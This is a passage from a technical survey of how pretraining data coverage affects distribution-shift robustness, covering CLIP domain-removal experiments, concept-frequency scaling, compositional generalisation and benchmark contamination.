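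Larger models were not reliably more robust. BERT Large's performance fell about as much as BERT Base's between the two kinds of film review, and fell more (25 points of correlation against 17) between headlines and another set of news sentences. More varied pretraining text may have helped. On questions about news articles, BERT Large fell from 67.2% on CNN stories to 59.8% on Daily Mail stories, while RoBERTa, which had trained on more text, went from 71.5% to 72.2%. But this compares two finished models that differed in more than their training data.

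The older models had pretraining too. Most of them used word2vec or GloVe, which learn one fixed vector per word from unlabelled text, so the experiment mostly compares deep pretraining with shallow pretraining. The amount of text can't explain the difference in robustness, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion.

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested ten models of these same types on film reviews after flipping some of the training labels. They concluded that the Transformers were less robust to noise than LSTMs and simple word averages. Their metric divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy, so a model scores well if its accuracy barely changes, even if that accuracy is low.

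With 30% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of averaged word2vec vectors fell from 80.8% to 80.5%, a ratio of about 130. RoBERTa's fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, a ratio of about 5, but it was still eight points more accurate than the word2vec average. BERT Large also stayed ahead of every older model. BERT Base was the exception, dropping from 91.4% to 80.4% and ending behind both LSTMs. These results show that pretrained Transformers can be sensitive to bad labels, but they give a developer little reason to prefer averaged word vectors.

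### CLIP on the variants of ImageNet

CLIP's results changed expectations for image models in 2021. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven natural distribution shifts, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network, makes five times as many mistakes on these test sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted test sets by up to 75%. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lose about 12.

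Some of CLIP's advantage comes from how it handles class names. One of the test sets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ordinary ImageNet model is marked correct for predicting "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Building the classifier from each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, nearly all of it from a few test sets whose classes match ImageNet's badly. This flexibility is useful, but it has little to do with handling unfamiliar images.

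CLIP's effective robustness almost disappeared when the researchers fitted a linear classifier to its features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, a 2022 workshop paper, compares the most robust classifiers to find what they had in common. Its criterion for robustness was 75% accuracy on ImageNet, with at least 90% of that accuracy kept under shift. Only CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and BASIC, met the criterion on natural shifts, and all three were trained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned images. No model met it on artificial shifts such as blur and noise, where CLIP kept only about 68% of its accuracy. Comparing finished models can't isolate which shared trait was responsible, because the large models trained on captions also had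 huge datasets and contrastive training.

### Which ingredient made CLIP robust

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, since more data of the same kind only moves a model along the usual trend line between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy under shift.

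To isolate the effect of captions, researchers went back to Flickr, the source of many ImageNet photos, and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained one model on these photos with captions and another on the same photos with ordinary class labels. The two models showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on the standard ImageNet test and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network made the captioned model more accurate but no more robust.

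They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping CLIP's kind of images but removing nearly all the language. They pretrained a network on only the photos from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photos. Then they fine-tuned it on the 11% of photos whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

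Prompts affected accuracy, but in more than a hundred trials, the only ones that raised effective robustness did so by making the model worse. Random guessing scores the same on every test set with the same number of classes, so adding random guesses to a classifier's predictions always shrinks the gap between its scores on those sets. Contrastive training on ImageNet photos alone gave little or no effective robustness, which left the choice of images as the remaining explanation. On this account, captions help indirectly, by letting developers use varied photos from the web without paying anyone to sort them into categories.

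The design is strong because it changes one factor at a time, but the best model had only about half the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, and captions could matter more at a larger scale. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) addresses the same question and, as its title suggests, concludes that captions improve robustness. Fang and colleagues also call the better images "more diverse" without measuring diversity. YFCC and much of ImageNet come from the same website, so the difference lies in how people selected the photos, which could affect robustness in many ways.

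### Why more sources can mean less robustness

Robustness depends on the source of the pretraining images as well as their diversity, so adding a new source may not help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources with 5 to 15 million captioned images each. No source was best on every shift. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, gave the best results on sketches. Images from Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-V2, which was built using ImageNet's own procedure, models from all six sources showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the new test set. The Wikipedia images, though carefully curated, gave no general advantage.

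Training on a mix of 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a dataset collected from web pages, gave effective robustness between the levels that the two sources gave alone, rather than combining their strengths. Using all 30 million images gave the same result, even though this included all the data used to train either single-source model. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

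The researchers could reproduce the mixture's line without training on the mixture, by averaging the outputs of two models that had each learned from one source. This suggests that a mixed model behaves like a compromise between the two, rather than one that uses whichever source suits the image. Adding LAION to YFCC can only add to the kinds of images the model has seen, yet it diluted robustness, so covering more kinds of images isn't enough, and the proportions matter too. The result concerns effective robustness, however, and a model trained on more data may still be more accurate on both test sets.

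### Objects, animals and fractals

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the pretraining data for a single task, recognising animals in the camera-trap photos of iWildCam. They fine-tuned every model on the same labelled photos and then tested it on cameras at new locations. Here the amount of data mattered most:

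- With 5,000 ImageNet photos, pretraining gave about the same robustness as training from scratch.
- With 25,000 photos, far fewer than the 129,000 in the labelled set, the models were already much more robust than those trained from scratch.
- Larger samples, up to the full 1.28 million, raised robustness further.

The content of the photos made little difference to robustness. Networks pretrained on about 600,000 photos from only ImageNet's 600 object classes were as robust as those pretrained on about as many from only its 400 animal classes. Few of the object photos can have contained animals, since only 1.1% of a sample of ImageNet photos had both object and animal labels. Pretraining on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photos, made networks no more robust than pretraining on an equal number of ImageNet photos. Using more classes with fewer photos in each also made no difference.

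But the type of image mattered. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals was better than no pretraining, though natural images gave much more robustness than ten times as many fractals. Realistic images from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked as well as real photos at 150,000 images and slightly worse at a million.

Fang and colleagues found that the kind of data matters and the amount doesn't, which seems to contradict Ramanujan and colleagues. But Fang and colleagues tested models directly on ImageNet and its variants, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues first fine-tuned every model on labelled camera-trap photos, which may have evened out differences between pretraining sets. The effect of quantity also levelled off. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet.

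Both findings may also be specific to their test sets. Pretraining had no such effect on the satellite images of FMoW, and Ramanujan and colleagues leave open why the two tasks differ. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets, 1,330 models in all, and found that the best choice depended on the shift.

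One of their datasets was Waterbirds, in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The score is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies worst, such as water birds on land. With ordinary data augmentation, a network pretrained on 14 million labelled photos scored 88.5%, and one pretrained to fill in hidden patches of 1.28 million photos scored 81.7%. On FMoW, the second network did better, with 39.1% accuracy in the worst region compared with 37.9% for the first. A developer therefore can't tell which pretrained model will be most robust to one shift from results on another.

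### Unlabelled data from the shifted domain

These models all learned from broad data that may not have resembled the test data. A developer who knows where a model will be used can instead collect unlabelled data from there, such as slides from a new hospital. To test this approach, Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples across eight of the WILDS datasets. The examples came from the shifted domain where possible, but from other cameras for iWildCam and other comments for CivilComments.

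The table compares supervised training on the labelled data with two methods that also use the unlabelled data: self-training, and self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The version of self-training was simpler for the text datasets than for the rest. All scores are for the shifted data, and higher is better.

| Dataset and task | Measure | Labelled only | With pretraining | With self-training |
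|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours | Accuracy (%) | 82.0 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| FMoW, land use | Worst-region accuracy (%) | 34.8 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| iWildCam, animals | Macro F1 | 32.2 | 29.0 | 32.1 |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellite images | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GlobalWheat, finding heads of wheat | Accuracy (%) | 50.5 | not tested | 49.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, activity of molecules | Average precision (%) | 28.3 | not tested | 27.5 |
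| CivilComments, abusive comments | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 66.6 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| Amazon, star ratings | 10th-percentile accuracy (%) | 54.2 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The only clear gains were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. Even on Camelyon17, data augmentation without any unlabelled data already raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, partly because changing an image's colours imitates differences in how hospitals stain their slides. On both datasets, methods that make the features of the two domains more similar did worse than supervised training. Most methods gave the expected gains with the same code on DomainNet's shift from photos to sketches, so faulty implementations are an unlikely explanation.

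For two of the image datasets, iWildCam and FMoW, the researchers also had the true labels of the "unlabelled" images. Training on those labels raised the iWildCam score from 32.2 to 44.0 and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 34.8% to 58.7%. The images were therefore useful, but the methods gained little or nothing from them without labels. For the two text datasets, true labels added only 2 to 3 points, so there was less to gain from the unlabelled text.

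Successful methods relied on augmentations, which is consistent with the theory that altered copies connect one domain to another. Cropping and recolouring work well for photos, but there was no equally good way to alter a molecule or a sentence without changing its label. The gains may also have been small because many of the models had already been broadly pretrained on ImageNet or general text. If so, the results also show the limits of broad pretraining, since those models still lost a lot of accuracy under distribution shift.

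Garg and colleagues avoided that complication by training every network from scratch. Contrastive pretraining on reference and shifted images helped on all eight of their benchmarks, with gains ranging from 3 points between two sets of small photos to 43 points on Visda, which includes synthetic renderings. Adding self-training after pretraining gained about 5 more points under shift, but less than one point when the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution.

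They also repeated the pretraining without the shifted images, so only self-training used them. Average accuracy was about 5 points lower than when both steps used them. Both versions used the same contrastive method, so the difference must come from pretraining on the shifted domain.

### Better features or a familiar test domain?

CLIP's robustness could have two sources. Training on 400 million images from the web may have produced features that work even on kinds of image absent from that data. Or the data may have included many sketches, paintings and oddly placed chairs, so that the "shifted" test sets resembled images CLIP had been trained on. Either would explain high scores on ImageNet-Sketch, but only better features would help a developer whose inputs are unlike the pretraining data.

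Radford and colleagues checked the pretraining data for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of test images had a near-duplicate, and the overlap raised overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points. ObjectNet's photos can't be in the pretraining data, because they appeared after OpenAI had assembled it. Memorised test images are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check doesn't address the second possibility, since a different sketch of the same kind of dog would not count as a duplicate.

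CLIP's results on handwritten digits suggest that broad pretraining helps less with images unlike those in the pretraining data. CLIP was only 88% accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a search found almost nothing like them in its pretraining data. Logistic regression on the raw pixels does better, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because that model learned from labelled digits and CLIP did not. But CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, which was common in its pretraining data.

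In the iWildCam results, pretraining on photos of furniture and tools prepared a network for wildlife as well as pretraining on photos of animals did. This looks like the best evidence for general features, but the pretraining data may have covered exactly the part of the input that shifted. The labelled photos already show the animals, while the background and the light change at a new camera. ImageNet's photos of objects vary widely in both.

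To separate the explanations, researchers have to train the same model with and without images like those in the test, as they have since done for CLIP. Familiarity with the test images has also become harder to rule out by other means. ObjectNet was safely new to CLIP in 2021, but it has now been public for years, and the training data of a model trained on a recent copy of the web may well include it.

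## What it means for unlabelled data to cover a shift

Whether the pretraining data contain inputs like those of the shifted distribution depends on what counts as "like".

An exact definition takes a representation φ, which describes each input by some of its properties, and a radius r, which sets how different two descriptions may be. The coverage of an input x is the number of pretraining inputs z for which

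distance(φ(z), φ(x)) ≤ r.

The coverage of a shift is then the share of shifted inputs with at least k such neighbours. If φ is the raw pixels and r is zero, only exact copies count as neighbours. If φ records only the style of an image, every sketch is a neighbour of every other sketch.

Different choices of φ, r and k give senses of coverage that are easy to run together:

| What the pretraining data contain | Example, for a test sketch of a dog |
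|---|---|
| The same item | That very sketch |
| A near-copy or paraphrase | The sketch cropped or recoloured (for text, the same question reworded) |
| The same domain with other content | Sketches of bicycles |
| Each factor but not the combination | Sketches of cats and photos of dogs |
| The same kind of input, very rarely | Two sketches of dogs among 400 million images |
| Nothing like it | Only photos of furniture |

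Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, use the term sample contamination for copies or near-copies of test items in the pretraining data, and domain contamination for other items of the same kind as the test items. Removing the copies and near-copies can leave most of the domain contamination in place. Earlier researchers had removed the images most similar to six ImageNet test sets from a web dataset, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images, or about 12 million, were renditions such as sketches and paintings. When they trained CLIP on natural images alone, it did much worse on renditions.

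### Three hard cases

Suppose a model is trained on sketches of cats and photos of dogs, then tested on a sketch of a dog. Its training data cover the style and the animal, but never together. This is enough only if the model has learned to recognise a dog independently of style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP on mixtures of this kind. The model reached 28.1% accuracy on sketches of classes whose sketches were left out of training, compared with 44.3% when they were included.

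Suppose a hospital buys a new slide scanner, which gives familiar tumours unfamiliar colours. If the old scanner could not have produced those colours, the shift is out-of-support for the labelled slides. The pretraining data may still cover it fully if they include unlabelled slides from the new scanner. They may perhaps cover it partly if they include slides from many other scanners. Counting how often the disease appears would not reveal the problem, because the change is in the colours rather than the disease.

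A question about an election held after the training data were collected is harder still. The data may contain thousands of almost identical questions about earlier elections, so the input would count as well covered by most measures. Only the answer is missing, and the familiar wording may make the model more likely to name the previous winner. Researchers can study this problem with language models trained only on text from before a chosen date.

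### Why a yes-or-no answer is too coarse

If coverage is defined by support, an input is covered when the distribution could reasonably produce it and uncovered otherwise. Under one strict geometric version, an input is covered only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region that contains all the training points and every straight line between two points in the region. Predicting on an input inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting on one outside it is extrapolation.

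Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with high-dimensional data almost every new input lies outside. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the dataset has more than about

2^(d/2) / d

points. With d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points, and an ImageNet photo at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers.

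Using a network's features instead of pixels didn't remove the problem. The researchers took a pretrained network with 512 features and checked how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With ten randomly chosen features, 90% did, but this fell to 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. Networks correctly classify many of the images outside the hull, so being outside it can't be enough to explain failure.

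In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that a network's features are highly redundant. He compressed the 128 features of small image classifiers into four or eight numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. Most test images were inside the hull in this smaller space, but closeness to training images still predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

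His networks were small and classified only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos, so four to eight dimensions may be too few for harder tasks. But the disagreement shows that whether a test image falls inside the training data depends on the representation. Counting the image's neighbours in the training data within a stated distance is more informative than classifying it as inside or outside.

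### How often a concept appears

The number of neighbours matters because models learn rare things badly. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the concept's words and an automatic tagger found the concept in the image. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

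Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency raised performance by about the same amount. The pattern remained after the 50 million images most similar to the test sets were removed from a dataset of 200 million, so near-copies of test items can't account for it.

The table gives average zero-shot accuracy for two CLIP models with the same image network, one pretrained on 12 million pairs (CC-12M) and the other on 400 million (LAION-400M).

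| Pairs showing the concept | 12 million pairs | 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

A line fitted to the four non-zero rows of the smaller dataset, taking typical counts of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000, is

accuracy ≈ 16 + 10.8 · log₁₀(count).

For a rare animal with 30 pairs, the line predicts 32% accuracy. Reaching 50% would take about 1,400 pairs, and reaching 60% about 12,000. Reaching 70% would take about 100,000, which is beyond the range of the table. If the animal's share of the dataset stayed the same, the dataset would have to grow from 12 million pairs to about 560 million for 50% accuracy, and to 40 billion for 70%.

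The other column suggests that this calculation is too pessimistic. In a dataset of 400 million pairs with the same mix, the animal would have about 1,000 pairs. The line predicts 48% accuracy at that count, but the larger model averaged 61% on concepts with just under that many pairs and 71% on those with more. The comparison is rough because each row contains different concepts for the two datasets, but the extra images of other things probably help with rare concepts too. The fitted line describes differences between concepts within one dataset, so it is a poor guide to what a larger dataset would achieve.

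The top row also seems at odds with the paper's title, because the larger model was about 52% accurate on concepts with no recorded pair. Udandarao and colleagues caution that their counts are noisy and miss some examples. The model may therefore have seen these concepts after all, or it may have learned them from related ones, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

Over two thirds of the concepts studied appeared in web datasets at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. Much the same concepts were rare in each dataset, with correlations between datasets of 0.63 to 0.97, so replacing one web collection with another is unlikely to fill the gaps. On a test set of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, OpenAI's CLIP scored 45.3%, compared with 75.5% on ImageNet. The best model tested fell less, from 83.4% on ImageNet to 71.9%. Some of the drop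 may reflect harder distinctions between classes rather than rarity.

Later work on much larger datasets fits the idea that more data helps most with rare content. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports results for models that each processed 100 billion training examples.

Drawing those examples from the full set of 100 billion pairs, instead of repeating 1 billion of them, raised the largest model's ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 75.1%. Its accuracy at locating household photos from around the world rose more, from 35.4% to 46.3%.

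### Familiar parts in new combinations

No dataset can contain every combination of objects, so it matters whether seeing each object in some other context is enough for a model to handle new combinations. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP matches photos to captions when the objects had each appeared in its pretraining data, but never all together. CLIP found the right photo for a caption about as well with these new combinations as with familiar ones.

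The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted the model's success. If dogs appear in a million pairs and ocarinas in 100, the mean is 10,000. Adding 900 pairs with ocarinas raises the mean as much as adding 9 million with dogs, so the rarest object limits the mean most.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the combination matters too. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information:

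PMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how often two words appear together, corrected for how common each word is by itself. On generated images that paired an ImageNet object with another object, CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs badly, which could explain some of this gap, but there was also a 10-point gap when small pictures of other objects were pasted onto real ImageNet photos.

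The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a caption with four objects as new even if every pair of them had appeared together, and they gave credit when the right photo was among the top ten. Naming one object next to another that it is unlikely to appear with is a stricter test.

An unseen combination of operations can also be equivalent to one seen in training. For example, sorting a word's letters and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting them. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to give the final result of such sequences. The models handled many unseen sequences, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when no test sequence was equivalent to one in training. Success on "unseen combinations" may therefore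 mean only that the test repeated functions the model had learned in training.

### Measuring coverage

**Text overlap** checks for long runs of words, often 13 in a row, that appear in both a test item and the training text. It takes little compute and finds exact copies well, but it misses paraphrases and can wrongly flag items that contain stock phrases.

**Nearest neighbours in an embedding** can find paraphrases and similar images, but the result depends on what the embedding preserves. An embedding that ignores lighting would place night photos next to day photos, so a shift to night would look fully covered by data that contains only day photos. Two items on the same topic can also be close even when training on one doesn't help with the other.

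**A domain classifier** sorts the pretraining data into kinds, such as natural images and renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers. At a strict setting, chosen for 98% precision, the classifiers identified 7.9% of about 200 million web images as renditions, compared with 13.9% at the default setting. The strict setting left 64% of the images in an ambiguous group, so the estimate depends heavily on how those images are classified. These percentages also don't show what the renditions depict.

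A density ratio compares how likely an input is under two distributions, and the ratio is easier to estimate than either probability alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to decide which shifted test images could have come from the reference distribution. The same method can compare pretraining data with shifted data.

Mix inputs from both sources and train a classifier to predict the source of each input. By Bayes' rule,

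p(x given pretraining) = p(pretraining given x) · p(x) / p(pretraining),

and the same holds for the shifted source. Dividing one equation by the other cancels p(x):

p(x given pretraining) / p(x given shifted) = [p(pretraining given x) / p(shifted given x)] · [p(shifted) / p(pretraining)].

The classifier estimates the first bracket, and the two sample sizes give the second. Suppose the mixture has 100,000 pretraining images and 50,000 shifted ones, and the classifier gives an image a 10% chance of coming from the pretraining data. The ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) · (50,000 / 100,000), or about 0.06.

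The classifier's probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the images it gives a 10% chance of being pretraining images are pretraining images. Large networks are often overconfident, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues rescaled the classifier's outputs. They treated images with a ratio below 0.2 as out-of-support.

That cut-off would be a misleading test of coverage. If renditions make up 7.9% of the web images and all of a test set, and the renditions in the two sets are alike, the ratio for each is about 0.08. The method would reject them all even though the web data contain 16 million renditions. A low ratio means that an input is less common in the pretraining data than in the test set, but the pretraining data may still contain many examples like it. The classifier can also use irrelevant differences, such as how each source compresses its images, and make coverage look worse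 than it is.

### Soft contamination

Developers of language models usually remove benchmark questions from training data by looking for overlapping text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which such filters miss. These are training examples that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. Soft contamination is the presence of such duplicates in the training data.

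The team searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training corpus is public. They embedded all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they took close matches from five training datasets and had another language model judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model then checked the matches it had judged to be duplicates.

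At least one duplicate was found for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Standard filters removed few of these duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Embedding similarity worked better but still needed a judge to confirm the matches, since only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

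The 76% figure is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With up to 500 pairs per problem, one false alarm in every 350 pairs would flag about three quarters of the problems. But the closest match alone was a duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems, and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so duplicates are widespread even if their exact share is uncertain.

Whether test questions in the pretraining data inflate scores depends on the model and the task. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on data that included copies of the MATH benchmark's test questions. With about 100 copies, accuracy rose sharply, but it fell back to around zero when the researchers reworded the questions or changed their numbers, because the models had memorised the text.

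Spiesberger and colleagues saw a different result when they fine-tuned Olmo 3, a much larger model. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, they trained it on duplicates of half the items. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as with exact copies. Training on text that was only similar to the items gave almost no gain. On MBPP, a Python programming benchmark, duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points and also helped on another programming benchmark, which suggests that the model learned something useful about Python. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, duplicates gave no clear gain and sometimes hurt performance.

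The team called the MuSR result shallow generalisation because scores on a related benchmark did not improve. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark, so a broader gain might not have shown up there. In a more realistic test, the team gave each seen MuSR item four duplicates among 10,000 training examples, a rate estimated from MBPP. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items than versions trained on clean data. Duplicates still made up 5% of the examples, which is a large share for one benchmark.

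This kind of search requires an open corpus. With one, outsiders can count how often a concept appears, look for paraphrases, and retrain a model without the relevant data. They can also find mistakes. For example, one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set. The developers have since corrected this.

When a training corpus is closed, outsiders have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three statistical methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a benchmark, which were correct in only 201 of 335 cases. One method worked well when the suspect data could be compared with data from the same distribution that the model had never seen. When the two sets differed in other ways, that difference could look like evidence of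 training. Outsiders who don't know what was in the training data can rarely be sure that their comparison set is suitable.

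## Image models trained with a domain removed

The web dataset LAION-400M is public, so researchers can remove one kind of image from it, retrain CLIP and measure what that kind contributed. They have done this to settle a dispute about whether CLIP must be trained on sketches and paintings to recognise them. If photos alone are enough, pretraining needs less coverage than the first premise of the argument for it requires.

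### Removing the images most like the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, had good reason to suspect that web training data contained images similar to those in the test sets. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had near-duplicates, compared with 35% of those with no close match.

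Their pruning rule uses the cosine similarity s between image embeddings from an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, it removes every web image x for which

s(x, t) > the largest s(z, t) of any ImageNet training photo z.

Suppose the ImageNet photo closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The researchers would then remove every web image more similar to the sketch than that, including near-copies and probably many other sketches of dogs. They also added ImageNet's photos to the web data, so the closest remaining image to each test sketch was exactly as similar to it as the closest image in ImageNet.

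They started from 200 million deduplicated LAION images and trained a new CLIP model for each test set. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on it from 50.2% to 44.8%. Pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the other four test sets, which consist of photos, the rule removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

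The model trained on data pruned for ImageNet-Sketch was 68.3% accurate on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the trend line for models trained on ImageNet predicts only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's effective robustness was therefore about 31 points, compared with about 36 before pruning. The team concluded that highly similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and that some other property of the data, such as its diversity, must explain the rest.

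But the rule compares content and style together, so it leaves sketches of other animals and objects in the training data, and CLIP could still learn to read line drawings from them. The researchers pointed this out, and doubted that anyone could define a whole domain fairly, since it's unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photo counts as a sketch.

### Removing the drawings and paintings

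A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated natural images from renditions anyway, using the classifier that had found about 12 million renditions still in the pruned data. Images that kept fine texture, such as fur, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, images of text and photos with large drawn elements counted as ambiguous. One annotator labelled the images. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority vote agreed with the original label on 93%.

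To collect photos, the researchers again chose a strict setting with 98% precision. It rejected 59% of the genuine photos, but the dataset of 200 million images was large enough to leave 57 million photos, which became LAION-Natural. A companion set, LAION-Rendition, has 16 million renditions. The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way, because these also mixed photos and renditions. About 10% of ImageNet-R, for example, appeared to be photos.

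They then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on different sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, of which five contain photos and seven contain renditions.

| Training data | Photos | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million photos replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million photos replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
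| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained only on photos was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on random web images. Replacing 13 million of the photos with renditions closed the gap and lowered accuracy on photos by less than one point. The renditions left in the pruned data would explain why the earlier pruning reduced accuracy so little.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. Each time, they divided the accuracy of CLIP trained on photos by the accuracy of CLIP trained on the same number of random web images. The ratio was about 1 or higher for test sets of photos and about 0.4 for most test sets of renditions, and it hardly changed with training set size.

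A constant ratio means that extra photos improve accuracy on renditions, but only in proportion to the gains of the model trained on random images. For example, if more data raises that model's accuracy from 10% to 40%, the accuracy of the model trained on photos rises from 4% to 16%, and the gap between them grows from 6 points to 24. The results between 4 million and 57 million images give no sign that training on photos alone would eventually catch up.

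CLIP still learned something useful about renditions from photos. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of photos, the models trained on more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings and paintings. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural kept its full effective robustness on test sets of photos, including ObjectNet, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R fell most of the way to that of ordinary ImageNet models. They concluded that training on web-scale data gives only an illusion of generalising to new domains.

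### Separating the style from the object

LAION-Natural leaves out sketches of dogs along with sketches of everything else, so training on it can't show whether CLIP needs to have seen a sketch of a dog to recognise one, or whether seeing dogs in paintings, or other things in sketches, is enough. Kempf and colleagues varied these kinds of exposure separately.

They started with about half a million captioned ImageNet photos and added images from DomainNet, which has photos and five other domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw, a set of rough doodles. They set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, among them lion, banana and saxophone. When sketches were the test domain, the four training sets contained:

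- photos of all the classes;
- photos, clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles of all the classes, but no sketches;
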